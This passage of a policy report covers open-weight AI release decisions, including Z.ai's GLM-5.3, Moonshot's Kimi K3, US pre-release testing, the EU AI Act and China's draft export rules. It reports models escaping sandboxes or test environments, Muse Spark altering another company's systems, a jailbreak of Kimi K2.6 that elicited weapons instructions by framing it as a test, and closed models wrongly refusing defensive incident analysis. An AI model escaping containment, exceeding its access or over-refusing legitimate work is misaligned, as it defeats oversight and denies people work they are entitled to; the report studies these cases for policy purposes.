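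The partners' reports made the problem slightly worse. Each reported flaw leads to a repair, and in open-source software the repair is public. Until users install it, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can use it as a guide to the flaw. Leaving the flaws unreported would have been no safer, because the model could find them again. But reporting them helps only if repairs reach users before the weights reach attackers. This is a reason to end a test period when most of the repairs are out. Z.ai instead announced the length of the delay in advance.

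Anthropic gave defenders much longer than Z.ai did. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They argue that GLM-5.3 has since made similar abilities available to everyone. If so, most of the defenders' head start came from the months when only closed models had these abilities, and Z.ai's delay added about two weeks.

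Keeping GLM-5.3 behind an API would not by itself have stopped Epoch's attacks, since Z.ai's own service did not block them. But it would have allowed Z.ai to add a filter for every user after reading Epoch's report.

Other Chinese developers have weakened their models instead of delaying them. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk. Z.ai might have been able to train a public version of GLM-5.3 without the hacking practice. Whether that would have prevented Epoch's result depends on how much of the model's skill came from that practice rather than from better programming, which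 Z.ai is best placed to test.

### The framework Z.ai helped to write

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for deciding when to release a model's weights. It applies only to models whose potentially harmful abilities are close to the frontier, so that most open releases don't require the extra work. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four factors together.

| Factor | Meaning | What changes with open weights |
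|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and supervision | People can use it anywhere, and the developer cannot see how |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of misuser gets the model at the same time |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | Reviewers must count what a well-funded team could add by further training |
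| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent harm and recover from it | Defenders can run and adapt the model too |

The environment, the threats and the model's capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement of this and offer no formula. Resilience belongs in that judgement because it can change after a model is released. GLM-5.3 became somewhat less dangerous on 27 October because Mozilla repaired a flaw in Firefox, even though the model's weights did not change.

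Publishing the weights makes the model's environment harder to supervise and lets more kinds of people misuse the model, which is why Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 78 on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54, but a criminal may get more help from GLM-5.3 because Anthropic can refuse requests to Claude and close the account.

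Tse and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may overlook flaws in a closed model because they can only reach it through an API. They also accept that developers might be able to raise the thresholds again if the people who examine open-weight models get better at spotting threats. These points narrow the difference between open and closed models but don't remove it. A more practical problem is that the framework does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be, so a developer that wants to publish can always set them just above the level of its latest model.

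Surprisingly, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek's policy includes it. According to Colville, Alibaba researchers reported in September that GLM-5.3 was the most likely of the models they tested to try to leave its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in search of answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Still, a company that downloads the model to run as an agent would want to know about the finding.

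The overall judgement places a model in the green, yellow or red zone. Even a green model needs basic safety practices and documentation. For a yellow model, the sites that host it share the work of protection with the developer. If a published model turns out to be red, it is too late to suspend the release, and Tse and colleagues can only suggest that hosting sites, companies and defenders limit the damage.

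The yellow zone is hard to reconcile with a staged release that ends in open weights. If the risk is tolerable only while access is restricted, publishing the weights removes the condition that made it tolerable. A developer can justify publishing them only if the model has become green by then, which requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even if someone deliberately makes the model more dangerous. Better defences or new test results could make the model green, but the end of a waiting period alone could not.

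Tse and colleagues nevertheless cite the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, without assigning the model to a zone. They write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. The release is partly in line with their advice, since Z.ai used vetted partners and opened access in steps. But they call worst-case tests, in which the model is trained further, a necessary step before open release, and they recommend publishing detailed evaluation data. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 includes no safety results and no worst-case test of this kind.

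Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, so the company was helping to judge its own release. The passage omits Anthropic's tests and Epoch's Firefox experiment, although both had appeared by November. Its only reference for the GLM-5.3 release is a statement Z.ai posted on X on 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The statement is therefore evidence of what Z.ai planned, but not that it had finished the evaluations when it published the weights.

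## Kimi K3 and the US review programme that leaves out open weights

A month before Z.ai's restricted test of GLM-5.3, Moonshot had also delayed publishing a model's weights, though it cited technical reasons. It launched Kimi K3 on its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those 11 days, an argument began in Washington over whether American companies should be free to use Chinese open-weight models. The US government was also preparing to test advanced models before release, but its programme reportedly covers only closed ones.

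### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI called K3 its most capable model in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), but conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table gives some scores from Moonshot AI's model card, also titled *Kimi K3*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2, rating) | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 |
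| Longer office projects (AA-Briefcase, rating) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 | 1,354 |
| Rebuilding software from scratch (ProgramBench) | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 71.9 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Research problems in physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

The first two rows deserve the most trust because Moonshot took them from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses the same two tests to place K3 very near the frontier at release. According to The Wire China, K3 took first place from Fable 5 on a popular front-end coding leaderboard within a day, which no Chinese model had done before.

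Accounts of K3's price differ. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes K3 as approaching American performance "at a fraction of the cost". *The Reaction of Financial Markets* points out that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute, charging $15 per million output tokens. RedMonk estimates that K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which puts its account between the other two.

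Most people use K3 through a hosting company because of the hardware it needs. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill about twenty 80-gigabyte processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. K3 saves computation by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the rest must still be available. Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 processors.

The programmer Simon Willison noted on the day the weights came out that OpenRouter already offered K3 from seven providers. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) also describes the new licence, which requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to make large hosts watch for misuse, but the clause Willison quotes is about protecting its revenue.

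Neither the announcement nor the model card gives results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Moonshot promised a separate technical report with further details of its evaluations. In the announcement, Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. It advises customers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

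### A government test before the weights came out

British and American government testers examined K3's hacking skills during the 11-day interval. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

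The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

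K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had to switch off the American models' protections to measure their full ability, but customers normally use those models with the protections on. The gap in ability is therefore a poor guide to which model would help a criminal more.

The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks. It does not mention any further training of K3. Such training raised GLM-5.3's scores and might raise K3's too.

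The Decoder offers a possible explanation for K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on an unproven accusation, and K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had given it little practice at hacking.

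MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that cybersecurity researchers also found that K3 had left its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

The speed of the K3 assessment is encouraging for pre-release review. In Just Security, a former US diplomat recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. K3's results were public a week after its API launch. But Moonshot had already promised the weights by 27 July, and neither government had the power to make it wait. Moonshot did reduce the hacking abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

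### The letter of 24 July

By 20 July, the press was reporting that the Trump administration had revived a plan to ban Chinese models. Axios reported that officials were also considering sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and Microsoft host. The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's copy.

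Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is doubtful for Meta, which had put Muse Spark 1.1 on an API two weeks earlier, but broadly right about the group's commercial position. The later support of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain by self-interest alone, since cheap open models compete with their main products.

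The signatories first argue on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without paying to train one or paying frontier prices, that competition lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data and work. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would send innovation overseas. They also ask it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful cases through targeted rules.

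On safety, they concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They also expect open models to become safer as more people examine them, as happened with open-source software.

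The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. Most software users want flaws repaired because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who uses a model to attack others will instead keep the version with the weakest safeguards. Outside scrutiny can still improve the next model and warn potential victims, but it cannot repair the copies that attackers keep.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for an open-weight model to cause harm means acting after copies have spread. Testing before release can provide evidence of danger without anyone being hurt, and the letter does not oppose it. The letter says openness makes evaluation and red-teaming easier, but not whether developers should be required to do either before publishing weights.

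The letter put American companies in an awkward position. A week earlier, Xi Jinping had urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and Fortune (2026) wrote that he and Nvidia's coalition were now making much the same case against restrictions.

### How Hugging Face used open models

The best evidence for the signatories' claim about defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after closed models had blocked the work. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that the company found two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when Hugging Face staff tried to take apart the attackers' code, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this as an attempt to build an attack.

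The case supports two of the letter's claims. The attack came from closed models, so keeping their weights secret had not made them safe. A victim also needed an unrestricted model at short notice, when a dispute with a provider would have done the most harm. Refusals also occur outside emergencies. On Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks.

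But Hugging Face used the open model to investigate an attack that had already happened. The case does not show that open models would have prevented the break-in, or that they help defenders more than attackers overall. The developer of a closed model could also have solved this problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. This works only if a company gets approval before it needs the model's help, which is easier for a large platform than for a small business.

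The same site also distributes many models without safeguards. A CBS News search there for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 results. Many may be versions of the same few models, but someone with harmful aims needs only one that works. Safeguards on unaltered models may also fail. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past those of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6. Mindgard got the model to respond as if it were in a test environment, and the model then gave instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and CBS News does not report whether the instructions were accurate.

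### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

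His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little effect on this danger, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His second worry is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to this second risk, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a model after its release.

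Amodei proposes three measures:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin.

The first two would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so they deserve some suspicion as safety proposals. The third would apply to Anthropic's own models too, and would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Tests would determine whether a particular open model was too dangerous, instead of a blanket ban or permission deciding in advance.

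He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed with its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years.

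This example is a good reason not to generalise from Hugging Face, which needed only software and computers to examine the attack and could start at once. But the example is no reason to restrict the many models that have little ability in biology.

Amodei does not specify how dangerous a result in mandatory testing would have to be to stop a release, or what would happen if a foreign developer published a model that had failed. He accepts that testing would need to be global to work and hopes that China would cooperate, at least against AI-assisted biological weapons, which it also has an interest in preventing.

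### The voluntary programme of August 2026

By then, the White House was close to introducing government tests. According to Mitchell, President Trump had signed an executive order on 3 June calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, reported on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day.

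The White House did not plan to publish its evaluation framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order is public, but most details of the programme come from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. The table follows Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Question | What Axios' sources reported |
|---|---|
| Who reviews the models? | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge |
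| Which models count? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines |
| When? | During a 30-day period before release |
| What must the developer do in that time? | Store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it |
| What about open models? | The framework excludes them, and nothing in it should restrict them after release |

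Companies were to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant but leaves less time for major changes. The sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the programme. They could not say which "trusted partners" would get early access to the models. The order makes the process for measuring cyber capabilities classified, for obvious security reasons, but does not require the rest of the framework to be secret.

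CAISI already had separate agreements that, by May 2026, let it test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the new framework involves more of the government, including the National Cyber Director's office, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI's parent agency, NIST. He has filed a freedom of information request for the framework's text.

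The evidence that open models are excluded therefore comes from press reports, although several outlets agree. According to the website AskFuzz, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI, which is consistent with those reports. Mitchell's sources added on 5 August that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models later. MacCarthy still described them as excluded on 13 August.

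CAISI does test open models outside the programme. Besides K3 and GLM-5.2, it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the month that model came out. These tests inform the public but do not give the government 30 days with a model before anyone can download it.

### Should the programme include open models?

Tse and colleagues recommend being stricter with models whose weights will be public, but the US programme leaves them out. A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because nobody can recall published weights.

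MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. A mistake by the testing company Irregular let version 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost a month after releasing the model through an API. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from equally rigorous tests merely because Meta planned to publish its weights, which it did in October.

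Testing an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. This is a stronger answer than MacCarthy's reply that people can weaken closed models' safeguards too.

The objection that the United States cannot control foreign developers is harder to answer. Moonshot can publish a model without American approval, and a voluntary programme gives it little reason to ask. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market and forbidding hosting sites and cloud companies from offering models that do not comply. He compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

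Such a ban would work better for large models than for small ones. Running K3 takes a large amount of hardware, which American cloud companies could refuse to rent out for that purpose. They couldn't stop someone who had copied a small model's files from running it on a laptop. Even for K3, a determined group could rent computers abroad, which is why MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China. He thinks the United States would have more to offer in such talks if its own rules covered open models.

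If a foreign developer offers a model through an API before releasing the weights, the government can test it even if the developer has not joined the programme. The K3 assessment took only a week. Officials could at least warn companies about any dangers before the weights came out, although they could not retrain the model through the API to find out how dangerous it could become.

Critics also worry that mandatory tests would take staff time and money from small firms, and that a company without lawyers in Washington may struggle to learn what the government expects. Theresa Payton, a former White House technology official, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would get a model into trouble. Limiting the review to the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, would spare most start-ups. A small company that built a frontier model would still be affected, and would need to know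 the threshold before it started. Publishing the rules while keeping the test questions secret would remove much of this uncertainty.

Secrecy could also allow political abuse. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary "in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate may fear export controls or other penalties. An open-weight developer could reasonably prefer to stay outside a process whose rules it cannot read. These are strong reasons to change how the programme works, but they also apply to closed developers, so they don't justify treating the two groups differently.

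A month's delay could make American open models less competitive with Chinese ones, which developers would still release freely, because interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks. But a 30-day review need not delay a launch by a month, since a developer could offer the model through its API while officials tested whether the weights were safe to publish. American developers have often taken more than a hundred days between announcing a model and publishing its weights, so the review would usually fit into time they already take. It would slow down a company that wanted to match Moonshot's 11 days, but that delay seems reasonable for a model near the frontier.

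As reported, the promise not to restrict open models after release does not rule out testing them beforehand. It is also unclear how the current definition applies to a model like K3, which customers could use only through Moonshot's services for its first 11 days. If an American company launched a model that way, officials would have to decide whether to count it as closed, because of how people could use it at launch, or as open, because the company had promised to release the weights.

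### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

On 1 September 2026, a US House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to support the use of American open models, identify obstacles to their use and coordinate with companies. Evans, who introduced the bill, says it also encourages "commonsense guardrails" to protect consumers.

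After the subcommittee vote, the bill still needed the approval of the full committee, both chambers and the president to become law. If it passed, the Commerce Department would promote open models and also test them for danger through CAISI. The two tasks are compatible if CAISI can publish unwelcome results promptly, but the long delay over DeepSeek R1 suggests it cannot always do so.

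## Government rules on open release in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models, whereas the American programme reportedly leaves them out. The Act excuses many open-source models from some paperwork, but developers of sufficiently powerful models have the same safety duties whether or not they publish the weights. China tests models before release mainly for their political and social content. It has encouraged open release for years, but in October 2026 it proposed export rules that would cover the weights of its largest models.

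### What an open-source model escapes in the EU

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), they cover any developer that makes such a model available in the EU, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A company in Beijing that lets Europeans download its model for free is therefore subject to the Act.

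The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the relevant part of the law, exempts developers of open-source models from two duties. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they trained and tested the model, or give companies the information needed to use the model in their own products. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, adds that a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there if its model qualifies. The table combines these exemptions with the duties in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart from the law firm Hogan Lovells.

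| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
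| Safety evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data, so a model can qualify without being open source in the strict sense.

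The MIT licence on DeepSeek's models and the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss meet the licence condition. Llama 2's licence is hard to reconcile with it because it required the largest companies to ask Meta's permission. Kimi K3's is too, because it requires some companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or set limits based on the number of users. A developer whose licence doesn't meet the condition may still publish its weights if it completes the required paperwork.

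BDO attributes the exemption to the value of open models for research, innovation and transparency. Publishing a model replaces some of the documentation, because a company that wants to build on it can examine it directly. But publication does not make a dangerous model safer, and it removes the developer's control over who uses it. It therefore makes sense that the exemption does not cover models that the law treats as a risk for large-scale harm.

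### When a model carries systemic risk

In the Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, for example to public health or security. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the law starts from the computing power used in training and presumes that a model above a set threshold carries systemic risk. *GPAI models*, an online guide, gives the threshold as 10^25 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

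A common estimate for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so a model of its design would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Muse Glimmer was trained on the outputs of a larger model, which can make a model more capable than the computing power used to train it suggests. The Commission's authority to designate smaller models is therefore important, although the Commission may not learn what a small model can do until the weights are public.

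Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks

None of these duties has an exception for open-source models.

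### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns these broad duties into a procedure. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.) Developers choose whether to sign the Code, and following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law. For a model with systemic risk, a developer that signs commits to the following steps:

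1. Write a framework for managing risks and notify the AI Office of it.
2. Identify the risks of the particular model and describe how each might lead to harm.
3. Evaluate the model and estimate the risks.
4. Compare the results with stated criteria for acceptable risk, and decide whether to go ahead.
5. Add safeguards where the risks require them.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market.

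The developer makes the decision in step 4 and must report to the AI Office before release, but it does not need approval. This resembles DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, except that here a public authority learns the reasons for a release. METR's complaint about gpt-oss, that outsiders could not see OpenAI's thresholds, would be easier to resolve if the AI Office received them. The public may still see only a summary, because the Code asks developers to publish shortened versions of their frameworks and reports "as necessary".

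Under the Code's rules on theft, a developer must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer can skip this protection if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is a sensible use of marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the Code does not use this comparison to excuse a weaker model from the rest of the risk assessment.

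Developers also commit to monitoring the model after it reaches the market, which is difficult when the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code acknowledges this problem and encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that use the model. Mistral, a European publisher of open weights, reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the Act.

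### A small model and a frontier model

Suppose a start-up in Lyon trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes it under the Apache licence. By the formula above, training the model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The start-up must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

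Developers who only adapt the model have even less to do. If their changes are large enough to make them responsible for a new model, the Code limits their documentation commitments to those changes. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, adds that models developed for research may also be fully or partly exempt.

If a company in Beijing trained a model like Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, using about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, the model would be over the threshold and would get no exemption, even under a free licence. The company would have to notify the European Commission, prepare the full documentation, and carry out all four duties in Article 55. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a foreign developer must also appoint its representative before placing a model on the market.

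EU law counts a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available in the EU. If a company launches a model through an API and publishes the weights 11 days later, as Moonshot did with K3, that date is the API launch. A company that follows the Code should therefore report to the AI Office before the API launch. If it already plans to publish the weights, its assessment should cover the model without server filters, because the public will be able to run it that way 11 days later.

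After publication, the company must still track serious incidents, even though it cannot see most of the model's users. It would depend on reports from hosting companies, security researchers and the press. It might never learn of an attack by someone with a private copy, or might learn of the attack without any evidence of which model was used.

### What the Commission can do about public copies

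The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that breaches the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers work well against a closed model, which the developer can switch off for European customers within hours. With an open-weight model, even a developer that cooperates fully could only stop offering the files, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. People who already had copies could keep using them.

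Enforcement can still improve later releases, because a fine gives other developers a reason to test before they publish. The Commission could also test a model that is already public and warn companies about it. But fines are less of a threat to a foreign developer with no property or income in Europe. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025. These models include DeepSeek's R1, which would face the additional safety duties only if it carried systemic risk.

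### Chinese support for open models until September 2026

China's existing rules also apply before release. *Beyond the Binary* finds that the country's 2023 interim measures for generative AI cover both open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that before releasing a model, a company sends test results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and gives it accounts and API access to run its own tests. Companies have not had to hand over the weights.

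Sheehan recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, though it still takes a lot of staff time, mostly to check political and social content. The required tests did not include hacking, but the regulator had begun to look at cyberattacks and required the developer MiniMax to add safeguards against writing malicious code.

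In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Two sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Graham Webster of Stanford University urged caution in his Transpacifica newsletter, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, because officials had not settled the scope of any limits and might never introduce them. He thought withdrawing published weights would have little practical effect, so any effective rule would have to apply to future models.

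Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes him as encouraging open source "without conditions". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's first point was openness but his second was the need for security and control, and that he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. This interpretation is more convincing, especially since the ministry was already discussing restrictions.

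Webster also considers why the Chinese government had not restricted open weights by August. He doubts that it feared dissidents using downloaded models, because they would still need heavily monitored platforms to reach many people. Cyberattacks and biological weapons seem to him more likely reasons to intervene. But Chinese developers were about six months behind the best American ones, so officials could expect new dangers to appear in American models first. They could then block the release of a Chinese model or require changes first.

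In September, the Homeland Security News Wire article reported that China's standards body had begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models, and that the planning ministry had linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. The rules could become the closest thing in Chinese policy to a review for open release, but they do not oblige developers to delay a model while they are still being drafted.

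### The October draft

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the proposed bans include AI tools that generate malicious code, adapt it to avoid detection, and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export certain tools that find software flaws.

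A licence requirement would also cover weights, source code and other core technology of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under it if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it. The largest Chinese models were at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of this threshold but twice the EU's.
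- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did in October, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

The last condition is the vaguest. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash might qualify because it was the most used model on OpenRouter in October, even though stronger models existed. The threshold of two trillion parameters is clearer but easier to avoid, since a developer could design a model just below it.

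Accounts also differ on whether a model must meet both the size and training-data conditions to be covered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) suggests that a two-trillion-parameter model would be covered if its developer had trained it on "important data", a Chinese legal category for sensitive information. Akin and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and training data as separate grounds for control, so the rule as they read it would cover a large model trained only on harmless data.

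The exceptions affect open release more than these thresholds do. The ministry explained the exceptions in a statement that IT之家 reprinted in full.

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| The developer releases it as open source | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
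| The developer installs it on another company's systems abroad | Ordinary licence |
| They use technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

An automatic licence would let the developer export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes this as letting exports "proceed upon registration". The statement does not mention a safety test for these releases. The government would therefore learn about the open release of a very large model, but the draft would not by itself require anyone to check that the model was safe.

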